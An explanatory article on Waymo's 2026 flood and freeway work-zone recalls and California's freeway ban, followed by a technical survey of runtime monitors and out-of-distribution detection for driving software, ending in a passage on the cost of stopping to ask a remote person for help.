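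The car had detected the limit, but the filing leaves it unclear which of the other two failures followed. The filing covers only faster roads, which suggests that something outweighed the water. Stopping in a live lane on a 40 mph road risks a collision from behind, and a planner that gives this risk a lot of weight might creep forward instead. But slowing down may have been the programmed response to doubtful water. That response is sensible in most uncertain situations, because a slower car has more time to look and can stop in a shorter distance. Water is an exception, since looking longer seldom reveals how deep it is.

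Waymo changed its cars' approved scope of operation the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood. This shifted the judgement from the car to staff with forecasts and maps. It works if the danger is predictable, but some floods evidently weren't. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

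Waymo also had only the interim measure when it filed. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report.

### Closed freeway lanes in the spring

The work-zone case has more stages. The spring dates and counts come from Waymo's filing as amended on 2 July (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The autumn dates and counts come from press accounts of the later recall and of California's order.

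| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five cars did the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | The repaired software reached every driverless car |
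| 25 June | Freeway driving began to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more did so |
| 11 November | California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covered 4,488 vehicles |

The letter from NHTSA (2026) acknowledging Waymo's spring recall gives the reporting date as 12 June, while NHTSA's earlier copy of the filing has a submission date of 17 June. The total of 13 cars is a minimum, because the safety committee acted on "these and other events" and the filing doesn't list the others.

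In Phoenix, Waymo wrote, the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, so they didn't detect that they had reached a limit. In the Bay Area, according to the company, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over the work zone, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Waymo didn't specify in the filing which explanation applied to each of the seven cars, and the form's box for describing the cause is blank.

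The ranking could go wrong because a closed lane is usually the emptiest part of a freeway. A planner searching for room to get away from a merging lorry will find it there, unless its scoring treats a line of cones almost like a wall. This explanation is plausible, but Waymo has not published the details that would confirm it.

Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May he and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco when the lanes ahead began to merge for construction. He remembered seeing signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up". Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). If his memory is right, the software may have been responding to the merging traffic and largely ignoring the roadworks. But he was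 frightened, which may have affected his memory, and CBS News doesn't connect his ride to any of the 13 cars in the filing.

### The June repair and the autumn entries

The June update addressed all three ways of failing. It improved how the car recognized freeway work zones and ranked them against other hazards, and it made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and to let remote assistance do more for a car that had entered one.

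The rule about slowing down is the most interesting part because it applies even when the software detects only that it "may be" in a work zone. Engineers still have to choose how much evidence should trigger it. If they require too little, cars will slow on a 65 mph road for a single stray cone, and somebody may run into them, but if they require too much, the rule will rarely apply when it matters.

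According to the filing, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, before the last cars received the update on 29 June. Clubic reports a gradual return at the end of July. Both could be true if the cars first returned without paying passengers, but neither source mentions this.

In the spring, 13 cars entered work zones over 38 days, and in the autumn 11 did so over 40 days. These similar totals don't prove that the repair did nothing, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its fleet has since grown. Nobody can compare the rates without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

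The entries also came in clusters. Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days. In the autumn, three cars entered the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and another three entered a work zone on 9 November. Because the cars share software, the number of entries overstates how many different scenes the software failed to handle. In each cluster, the first car's mistake did not stop later cars from entering.

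Judging by Waymo's account of the second recall, the system failed in the autumn mainly at recognition. If so, the new ranking and speed rule could not take effect, because the system had not recognized what they applied to. Waymo's restriction of 6 November did not prevent the events in the last three entries either. The new recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, whereas the June one covered only the fifth.

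Koopman, speaking to The Verge, attributed the problem to Waymo's move towards end-to-end training. According to Clubic's summary, he thinks such software has trouble with subtle details, such as a space between two cones, when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. His explanation fits the Bay Area entries well, but it is an outsider's inference. Waymo describes its design as only partly end to end and doesn't discuss it in the filing. Software with hand-written rules can also fail at a gap in the cones if nobody wrote a rule for gaps.

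### California's freeway ban

The California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV cited the three cars near Burlingame and the attempt on 6 November to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A spokesperson called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because it had repeatedly entered active work zones, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

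The ban covers driverless testing as well as rides. Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), this is the company's second freeway pause since the 2025 launch. The June filing also records a restriction, which may have been narrower, in April after the Phoenix entries.

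Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it gave the same answer for all the closed-lane events in the new recall. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if one such entry in ten ended in a collision, 11 in a row would pass without one almost a third of the time:

0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

People on foot in a closed lane have little protection apart from the closure, and a collision at freeway speed is likely to kill them. The DMV did not publish a comparison with human drivers, and Waymo's own safety figures leave out freeways. The ban is therefore based on the kind of mistake and the fact that it happened again after a repair, without any evidence that Waymo's cars drive worse than people on freeways overall. That seems a reasonable basis for a temporary restriction, since the company had told regulators in June that it had a remedy.

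To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations", in CBS News' paraphrase of the DMV. The first two are specific enough to test, for example by setting up closures on a track with cones in many arrangements. The last is open-ended, so a company can't satisfy it by working through a list.

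### Do people know their limits?

People who complain about these incidents usually assume that a human driver would have known better. Most would at a closed ramp, but research on how well drivers judge themselves has had mixed results.

Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked American and Swedish students to rank their driving against that of the others in their group. About 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes put themselves in the safer half, and 93% and 69% in the more skilful half. At most half of each group could be right. Some of this may come from different ideas of good driving, because a cautious driver may value caution and a quick one quick reactions. Rating one's own driving highly is also different from missing a danger on the road.

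In *Drivers' Ratings of Different Components of Their Own Driving Skill*, Horswill, Waylen and Tofield (2004) found that British drivers overrated their ability to spot hazards more than their ability to handle the car. Drivers need to spot hazards to realize they are getting into trouble.

A person driving at night can pass the limits of her vision without any warning. In *Nighttime Driving Accidents and Selective Visual Degradation* (1977), Leibowitz and Owens explained that people use vision both to guide their movement and to recognise things. Guidance holds up well in dim light, so steering feels almost as easy as by day, but recognition gets much worse. A driver who judges her vision by how well she is steering will not slow down, and may see a pedestrian in dark clothes too late. Similarly, a Waymo car can follow its lane perfectly while its software misreads traffic cones.

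Sleepy drivers often notice that they are sleepy and keep driving. In *Falling asleep whilst driving*, Reyner and Horne (1998) had 28 young adults drive a dull road in a simulator for two hours. Those who had serious lapses had known well beforehand that they were sleepy, and were typically fighting to stay awake by the time they lapsed. Several of them still did not accept that being so sleepy made them likely to fall asleep. This matches the second kind of failure, in which the driver notices the limit but keeps going because they want to arrive.

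Longer-term tiredness is harder to notice. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) restricted some volunteers to six hours of sleep a night or less for two weeks. By the end, their performance on tests of attention and memory had fallen about as far as it does after one or two nights without sleep, but they rated themselves only a little sleepier than at the start. These laboratory tests are only indirect evidence about driving, but a commuter who has slept badly for weeks probably has little idea how slow she has become.

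People also drive into floods. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of moving water can carry away most cars, and it attributes more than half of flood drownings to people driving into floodwater. Some of the victims were driving in the dark and didn't see the water, but many must have seen it and driven on, as the Waymo car did after detecting it.

Human drivers enter work zones too. In annual surveys by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade body, between about half and two thirds of highway contractors have reported that a vehicle crashed into one of their sites in the previous year. Around 900 people a year have died in American work-zone crashes recently, most of them drivers and passengers. Many of these deaths happen when cars hit the queue before the closure, so the total is not a count of deaths from intrusions.

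These figures aren't comparable with Waymo's 24 listed entries. Contractors mostly report crashes, and police seldom record a driver who drives between the cones by mistake and then leaves, whereas Waymo's recall filings cover entries in which nobody was hurt. A fair comparison would need cameras at closures that recorded every vehicle, as Austin's bus cameras do, and a count of each kind of vehicle that passed.

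People seem to be better at noticing that a scene is strange than that they are impaired. Hogan, who stayed behind the police at his first rolling roadblock, writes that he was "plenty confused" by it. Driving systems tend to have the opposite strengths. A car can check its own cameras and computers many times a second and detect a fault at once, and it has no desire to get home that might lead it to keep driving. But in the closed lanes, Waymo's cars had no equivalent of the confusion that made Hogan slow down.

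## Methods for detecting an unfamiliar situation

Engineers can give a driving system some equivalent of Hogan's confusion by adding a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the car drives and raises an alarm when the software's output looks unreliable.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort these monitors into three types. An operating-domain monitor checks conditions such as place and weather. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike those on which engineers trained the system. An error monitor looks for signs that a network is about to be wrong, however ordinary the input. Their test case is a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, but the types apply to cars too. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of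 AI and Autonomous Systems*, give examples from a car's traffic-sign detector that fit them well:

| Type of monitor | A sign it should catch |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | a Chinese sign, when the car was built for European roads |
| Out-of-distribution | a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images |
| Error | a sign that the training images covered but the network never learned |

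Most detection methods measure how unfamiliar an input is, because engineers can do this without knowing the right answer. But a network can handle some unfamiliar scenes and fail on ordinary ones, so Dario and colleagues call unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best.

### Scores from a single network

A network that labels objects computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

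pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the network's highest label probability falls below a threshold, perhaps 70%. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2017. It adds almost no computation, since the network already calculates these values, and it works when the network gives two labels similar probabilities.

It often fails on objects that fit no label, because the probabilities must add up to 100% across the labels that engineers chose. Only the differences between raw scores affect the result, as in this invented example:

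| Object | Vehicle score | Pedestrian score | Cyclist score | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van | 10 | 6 | 5 | 97.6% | −10.0 |
| Mattress in the road | 1 | −3 | −4 | 97.6% | −1.0 |

A network that sorts objects into vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists can be as confident that a mattress is a vehicle as it is about a van. This happens because the mattress, though it looks very little like a vehicle, looks even less like a pedestrian or a cyclist.

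The energy score keeps the information that the probabilities discard:

E = −log Σ e^(zⱼ)

A very negative energy means at least one label fits strongly. The van gets −10 and the mattress only −1, so a threshold at −5 would separate them. Energy fails when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a familiar one. For example, a stop sign printed on a billboard can score as highly as a real one. Ordinary training also does nothing to keep the raw scores low for objects the network has never encountered.

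Distance scores compare an input with the training examples themselves. Inside the network, each object becomes a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new object's features x lie from the average μ for a label, allowing for how much the features normally vary (Σ):

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the features vary independently, this amounts to counting standard deviations. Suppose that pedestrians in the training data average 1.7 metres in height, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.4 metres per second in speed, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A person 1.8 metres tall on an electric scooter, moving at 5 metres per second, is 1 standard deviation from the average in height and 12 in speed:

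d = √(1² + 12²) ≈ 12

A monitor would flag this rider. If the network had kept height but not speed, the distance would be 1 and the monitor would treat the rider as an ordinary pedestrian. A nearest-neighbour score, based on the distance to the closest training examples, has the same weakness. A network keeps the features that helped it in training, and these may not include the one that makes a new scene dangerous. For example, a closed lane with a gap in its row of cones may have nearly the same features as thousands of empty, open lanes.

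### Disagreement among several networks

Engineers can also train several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point. The networks usually agree on scenes that the training data covered well and may disagree elsewhere. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, turns this into a score:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

disagreement = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of the networks' H

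With two possible answers, H runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split. Here are three invented results from four networks, each estimating the probability of a yes:

| Question | Networks' answers | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the van change lanes? | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Is the lane beside the gap open? | 98%, 98%, 2%, 2% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
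| Is the lane beside the gap open? | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The networks are all unsure about the van in the same way, which suggests that chance in the scene is the cause (aleatoric uncertainty). Each network is confident about the lane, but they disagree, which suggests that training didn't settle the question (epistemic uncertainty). A single network that gave a probability of 50% in both cases could not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

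If all four networks are confidently wrong about the lane, the score is zero and the monitor raises no alarm. This can easily happen when the networks have the same design and learn from the same recordings.

Four networks also need about four times the computing of one. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and compares the outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tests two versions of a model that predicts the paths of highway traffic. They are labelled DE and MCD, the usual abbreviations for an ensemble of networks and for dropout. Each outputs a region that should contain a car's true position 95% of the time. Both versions missed that target noticeably and came close only after a correction based on past errors.

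### Conformal prediction

That correction, conformal prediction, takes any forecast, however crude, and adds a margin based on how wrong the forecaster has been before. Suppose that software predicts where nearby cars will be in two seconds. Engineers run it on nine recorded cars that were not in its training data, and measure how far each prediction was from the car's actual position, in metres (the numbers are invented):

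0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.4

To cover the true position with probability 1 − α, they use the kth smallest of the n errors as the margin. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the brackets mean rounding up:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 1.6 metres. The planner then keeps the car at least 1.6 metres from each predicted position.

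The formula works because the next error, if it comes from the same kind of driving as the nine known ones, is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among all ten. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is at most 1.6 metres.

For 90% coverage, k is 9 and the margin grows to 2.4 metres. For 95%, k is 10, but there are only nine errors, so no finite margin is enough. The engineers would need at least 19 errors to set a finite margin at that level.

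The guarantee is an average over all scenes, so a margin can cover 80% of cars overall but a much smaller share of those turning left across traffic. It is also an average over possible calibration samples. If each sample contains only nine errors, about one in five will give a margin that covers less than 70% of cases. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) therefore measures how often a calibration sample delivers the promised coverage, as well as the average coverage.

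### When a new city breaks the guarantee

The main assumption is exchangeability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the new case has to follow the same distribution as the cases used to set the margin. Suppose the company moves to a city where drivers turn and change lanes more abruptly, and every prediction error doubles. The 1.6-metre margin now covers only the cases whose errors were previously 0.8 metres or less, which is five of the nine. Coverage has fallen to about 56%, but the software still reports 80%.

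A new city doesn't always make a predictor's errors larger. In an experiment on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* calibrated a predictor's error margins in Boston and tested them in Singapore. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. The predictor assumed that each vehicle would keep its speed and heading, so its errors depended more on how vehicles move than on which city they were in. But the margins were too large to be practical, growing from about 1 metre at half a second ahead to about 27 metres at six seconds. A planner that stayed out of a circle 54 metres across for each vehicle would hardly ever move. Better predictors have smaller errors, but may rely more on local driving habits.

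*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports average coverage of 90.9%, against a target of 90%, for pedestrians in five places that the predictor had not trained on. However, it set the margins using half of the test recordings from each new place, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work in a city where a company has not yet collected data.

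The same paper set margins on slow nuScenes traffic, below 5 metres per second, and applied them to faster traffic. Coverage rose to 99.8%, which the paper presents as evidence that the method never covers too little when speeds change. It did not test the reverse. Fast traffic was easier to predict, so margins set on it would probably be too narrow for slow traffic. Outside driving, shifts in the data can break the guarantee. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the standard method missed its coverage target in some of the test environments.

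If engineers know how the new city differs, they can reweight the old errors, using a method that *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes. Each past case gets the weight

w(x) = (how common x is in the new setting) / (how common x was in the old one)

Suppose the three largest errors in the example came from left turns, and left turns are three times as common relative to other driving in the new city. Each of those errors then counts three times, and the 80% margin rises from 1.6 to 2.4 metres.

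Reweighting corrects for a different mix of situations, but it assumes that drivers in the same situation behave as they did in the old city. If drivers in the new city cut corners more often, the old errors don't represent the new ones, even after reweighting. For gradual change, engineers can give recent errors more weight, but this corrects the margin only after those errors have happened.

Other versions widen the margin to allow for any shift up to a chosen size, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies one to planning. Someone has to choose that size before knowing what the new setting is like, and if it is too large, the car may have no path that keeps the required margin.

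### Other sensors and plain geometry

All the monitors described so far depend on the network they check, or on similar networks. Traditional safety engineering instead compares measured quantities with rules that experts wrote. Dario and colleagues note that such a check can treat a machine-learning system as a black box if other sensors observe the same scene. They add that such checks are hard in computer vision, where networks have no straightforward alternative.

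Simple physical checks are easier than judging whether a situation is unfamiliar. A short program can use lidar's distance measurements to check whether anything taller than 30 centimetres stands in the car's path within its stopping distance. The program doesn't need to identify the object, so it would react to a mattress, a fallen tree or a person lying in the road, as long as the lidar detected them above that height.

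Another check uses only the main system's output over time. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor by Chen and others that flags objects with implausible sizes or positions, labels that keep changing, and objects that vanish. In Tempe, the Uber software had changed its label for Elaine Herzberg at least three times by 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car still had time to stop. A monitor that counted label changes could have slowed the car. Herzberg entered the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before impact, so a check for objects in that lane would have been too late to prevent the collision, but it could have reduced the car's speed.

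It is easy to choose the right monitor after a crash. On ordinary streets, a monitor that flags changes in object labels would raise false alarms because the labels of distant objects often flicker. A lidar-based monitor would also raise them because lidar picks up steam and spray.

Geometric checks also can't determine whether a clear space is safe or legal to enter. A closed freeway lane is usually empty, so a check for obstacles wouldn't flag it. Floodwater is flat, and the space beside a stopped school bus is often clear. A geometric check would have done little to prevent the problems that led to Waymo's recalls over floods, work zones and school buses.

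### Results on road scenes

Researchers test detectors by putting strange objects in road images and checking how well each detector finds them. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detectors on AnoVox, a set of simulated road scenes. The study used 1,850 frames from ten scenes, and about 14.8% of the frames contained an anomaly. The detectors were trained only on normal frames.

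| Method and the network that supplies its features | Ranking of images | Locating the object | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly, DeiT-Small | 1.00 | 0.66 | 45 ms |
| Dinomaly, DeiT-Tiny | 0.99 | 0.66 | 19 ms |
| CFA, WideResNet | 0.96 | 0.68 | 195 ms |
| PatchCore, WideResNet | 0.99 | 0.09 | 333 ms |
| PaDiM, WideResNet | 0.98 | 0.28 | 24,000 ms |
| PaDiM, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.46 | 45 ms |

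The ranking column (image AUROC) is the chance that a random abnormal image gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The locating column (pixel average precision) measures how well the flagged pixels match the object. PaDiM uses Mahalanobis distances and PatchCore uses nearest neighbours. Dinomaly learns to reconstruct the features of normal scenes and flags places where the reconstruction fails.

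A method can rank images almost perfectly and still be poor at locating the strange object in them. PatchCore is the most extreme example. Genilotti and colleagues think it locates objects poorly because it stores small patches of normal images without recording where they belong in the scene. Location matters a lot for planning, because a car should respond differently to a strange object in its lane than to one on the pavement.

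Methods also differ widely in accuracy on real photographs. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) collects results on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images of roads with unexpected objects. The best method, OodDINO, had an average precision of 95.2%. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, it wrongly flagged 2.1% of the familiar ones. PEBAL, a method from 2022, had an average precision of 45.1% and wrongly flagged 44.6% of the familiar pixels. The set is small, and researchers have been developing methods against it since 2019, so the best scores may partly reflect tuning to it.

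A detector can also get near-perfect scores because of how researchers assembled the test. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a detector to distinguish clean roads from damaged ones, and its scores separated the two almost perfectly. But the clean roads came from one collection of photographs and the damaged ones from another, taken with different cameras in different places. The team concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the collections apart.

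### Language models as monitors

Some dangerous scenes contain only familiar things in unusual combinations, such as traffic lights on the back of a lorry. Detectors that look for strange objects tend to miss these, so researchers have turned to vision-language models, which take in images and answer questions in text. These models are trained on huge amounts of general material, which may include fire hoses and film sets that no driving recording contains.

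Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, showed more than 30 models real driving images and asked whether each scene was anomalous. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 85% of the time but caught only 70% of the anomalies. It took about 25 seconds per image, and a car at 25 mph travels nearly 280 metres in that time. GPT-5 caught 77% and took even longer. Results improved when the team had a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before answering. With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 90% of the anomalies, up from 62%.

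They then trained a small open model with seven billion parameters on such answers, many of which people had corrected. It caught 90.8% of the anomalies in a balanced set of 1,020 test images, with an accuracy of 93.8%, and took 0.08 seconds per image. This shows that the need for speed doesn't necessarily rule out language models. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the score is weaker evidence of how well the model detects kinds of anomaly that the collection doesn't contain.

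Detecting hazards is harder in video than in still images. Runwal and colleagues ran a model of the same size about twice a second on clips from practice material for Britain's driving theory test. It caught 77.3% of the hazards but raised false alarms on 47% of the ordinary stretches. When they compressed the model more heavily to save memory and time, it caught only 10.6% of the hazards, although the same compression had worked well on still images. They write that the monitor must not be the only safety layer until it reaches their safety target of 90%.

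Some of the same researchers later changed the question. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, point out that a strange scene is a problem only if the car responds wrongly. Driving past a picture of a stop sign is right, and braking for it is wrong. Their monitor works in two steps:

1. The model watches the clip up to 2.5 seconds before its end and chooses what a driver should do: continue, slow, stop or wait.
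2. The monitor compares this with what the car then did, using a fixed rule, and flags a mismatch.

On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77.3% of the wrong responses, compared with 53.6% when the model judged the whole clip in one step. False alarms rose from 7.2% to 12%.

The monitor has a serious weakness in detecting missed hazards, which its average score doesn't show. In a published breakdown, a variant with nearly the same overall score caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose or a flood. The variant also took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip. The method is currently better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to stopping a car.

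*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) covers driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. A separate language model checks whether the path matches the reasoning. Adding lane information raised the checkers' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. Such a check can catch a model that writes "stop for the cones" and plans to drive on, but not one that wrongly writes that a closed lane is open and then drives into it.

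### Why rare scenes swamp a good detector

Suppose that a fleet meets a million scenes, of which 100 are novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. It catches 95 novel scenes and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so under 1% of its alarms are real:

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If false alarms fall to 0.01% of ordinary scenes, there are about 100 of them, and roughly half of all alarms are real. The general formula, with r for the share of scenes that are novel, s for the share of those that the detector catches and f for its false-alarm rate, is

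real share = sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

So to be right about half the time, a detector needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the rate of novel scenes. Applied to the published language-model monitors, again with 100 novel scenes in a million, the formula gives:

| Monitor | Catches | False alarms on ordinary scenes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | 91% | about 3% | 0.3% |
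| Adejumo and colleagues, two steps | 77% | 12% | 0.06% |
| Runwal and colleagues, video | 77% | 47% | 0.02% |

The monitors' test sets probably contain harder "ordinary" scenes than most streets do, so this overstates their false-alarm rates a little. But the rates would have to fall by a factor of several hundred or more to change the conclusion.

Test sets can also make alarms look more reliable than they would be on the road. On still images of roads, 83% of the alarms from Runwal and colleagues' best setting were right, which met their target for avoiding false alarms. But 79% of those images showed damaged roads, so a program that flagged every image would have been right 79% of the time.

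Small test sets can't show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. A detector with no false alarms on 510 ordinary images could still have a true rate of about 0.6%. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 independent ordinary scenes with no false alarms. Large fleets do enough ordinary driving to supply them.

False alarms matter more when the detector runs more often. At ten scenes a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means an alarm every ten seconds on average, and a rate of 0.01% means one every 17 minutes. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several in a row. Requiring two delays detection by a tenth of a second and misses a few unfamiliar scenes. It also reduces false alarms by less than the drop from 1% to 0.01% that would occur if they were independent, because a shadow that triggers one alarm is still there a tenth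 of a second later.

### Can a detector catch what nobody foresaw?

A sceptic can argue that all these numbers miss the point, because the tests contain only strange things that somebody thought of. The argument goes like this:

1. A detector has to learn or assume how unfamiliar scenes differ from familiar ones.
2. Its makers have no examples of the kinds of novelty that they didn't foresee.
3. How it behaves on those therefore depends on an assumption that they could not test.
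4. So nobody should trust it on them.

Mathematical work on when detection is possible supports much of this. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a detector that learns only from familiar examples and is then given a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar examples are.

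"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection is not learnable if the unfamiliar examples can be anything, because they can overlap with the familiar ones. Suppose a lane that looks empty at night is usually open, but is occasionally closed and its cones have been knocked away. The sensors record the same thing in both cases. Whether a detector should flag the lane depends on how often such lanes are closed, which it can't learn from examples of open lanes alone.

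It can be impossible to learn to detect unfamiliar situations even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. If all the training drives took place in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, trouble might start at 11 millimetres or at 50, and the data would fit both. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it doesn't help in practice.

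Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the number of examples a detector needs vary from case to case, with no limit fixed in advance. They confirm that even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, but some extra assumptions are. One is that unfamiliar inputs lie more than some known distance from familiar ones. Their method then accepts an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example, which is in effect a nearest-neighbour score.

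They suggest that practical detectors may work well because real data and benchmarks happen to meet conditions like these. A mattress on a road probably meets them, since it looks unlike anything in normal traffic, but a gap in a row of cones probably doesn't, because it looks much like an ordinary lane.

No detector is guaranteed to catch every kind of novelty, and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. But the theorems concern the worst case, and a detector without a guarantee can still catch a lot. The methods tested on AnoVox never trained on an anomaly, yet several of them ranked almost all the abnormal images above the normal ones. Makers can't use such a score to guarantee that a detector will recognise the next unfamiliar situation. A company can get some evidence of how well it will do by freezing the detector and testing it on incidents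 reported afterwards, which its engineers could not have designed it around.

Sceptics must also account for independent checks. A lidar check for obstacles can stop the car for a thing in the road without recognising the scene as novel. If a camera network misses 5% of dangerous objects and the lidar check independently misses 5%, together they miss only 0.25%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If fog causes two of the five percentage points for each system, and hides the same objects from both, together they miss about 2%. Independent checks also help only with dangers that the extra sensor can measure, which may not include a closed lane.

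A broader reply is that the detector should be judged as part of the car. Hodge and colleagues place detection inside a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers work out how each component could contribute to a hazard, set requirements for it, and keep checking after launch whether their assumptions still hold. For novel scenes, the quantity of interest is roughly

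harm = (how often novel scenes occur) × (share missed) × (share of those handled badly) × (share of those that hurt somebody)

If 100 scenes in a million are novel, the detector misses 5% of them, the software handles a fifth of the missed scenes badly, and a tenth of those lead to harm, then harm occurs in one scene in ten million. A company can lower this rate without changing the detector by narrowing the operating domain or making the cars drive more slowly.

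This formula is a better way to judge a car than asking whether its detector is perfect, but for unforeseen scenes every factor in it is a guess. Driving experience is the only direct check on the product of those factors. A fleet's crash record includes the harm from situations nobody predicted, whether or not a monitor flagged them. But it covers only the roads and software that produced it, and Waymo's published record leaves out freeways, where its cars drove into closed lanes.

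## Stopping, and asking a person for help

When a driving system detects a problem, it can slow down, stop where it is, leave the lane, or ask a person elsewhere a question and wait for the answer.

Slowing down is usually the least disruptive choice, although it did not help the Waymo car at the flooded road. Leaving the lane clears the way for others, but the car has to drive through a scene that its software may have misread, as Cruise's car did when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. Stopping is often the safest choice, but a stopped car is an obstacle, and the harm it does depends on where and how long it stands.

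### What a stop costs

Suppose that going on costs 1,000 units of harm if the software has misread the scene, and that standing still costs a certain amount per minute. If the person who answers is always right, stopping to ask beats going on when

p × 1,000 > (cost per minute) × (minutes until the answer)

where p is the chance that the software has misread the scene. With invented costs per minute, the car should stop and ask if p is above these values:

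| Place | Cost per minute of standing still | Answer takes 15 seconds | Answer takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet side street | 0.1 | 0.0025% | 0.05% |
| Busy junction | 2 | 0.05% | 1% |
| Freeway lane | 50 | 1.25% | 25% |

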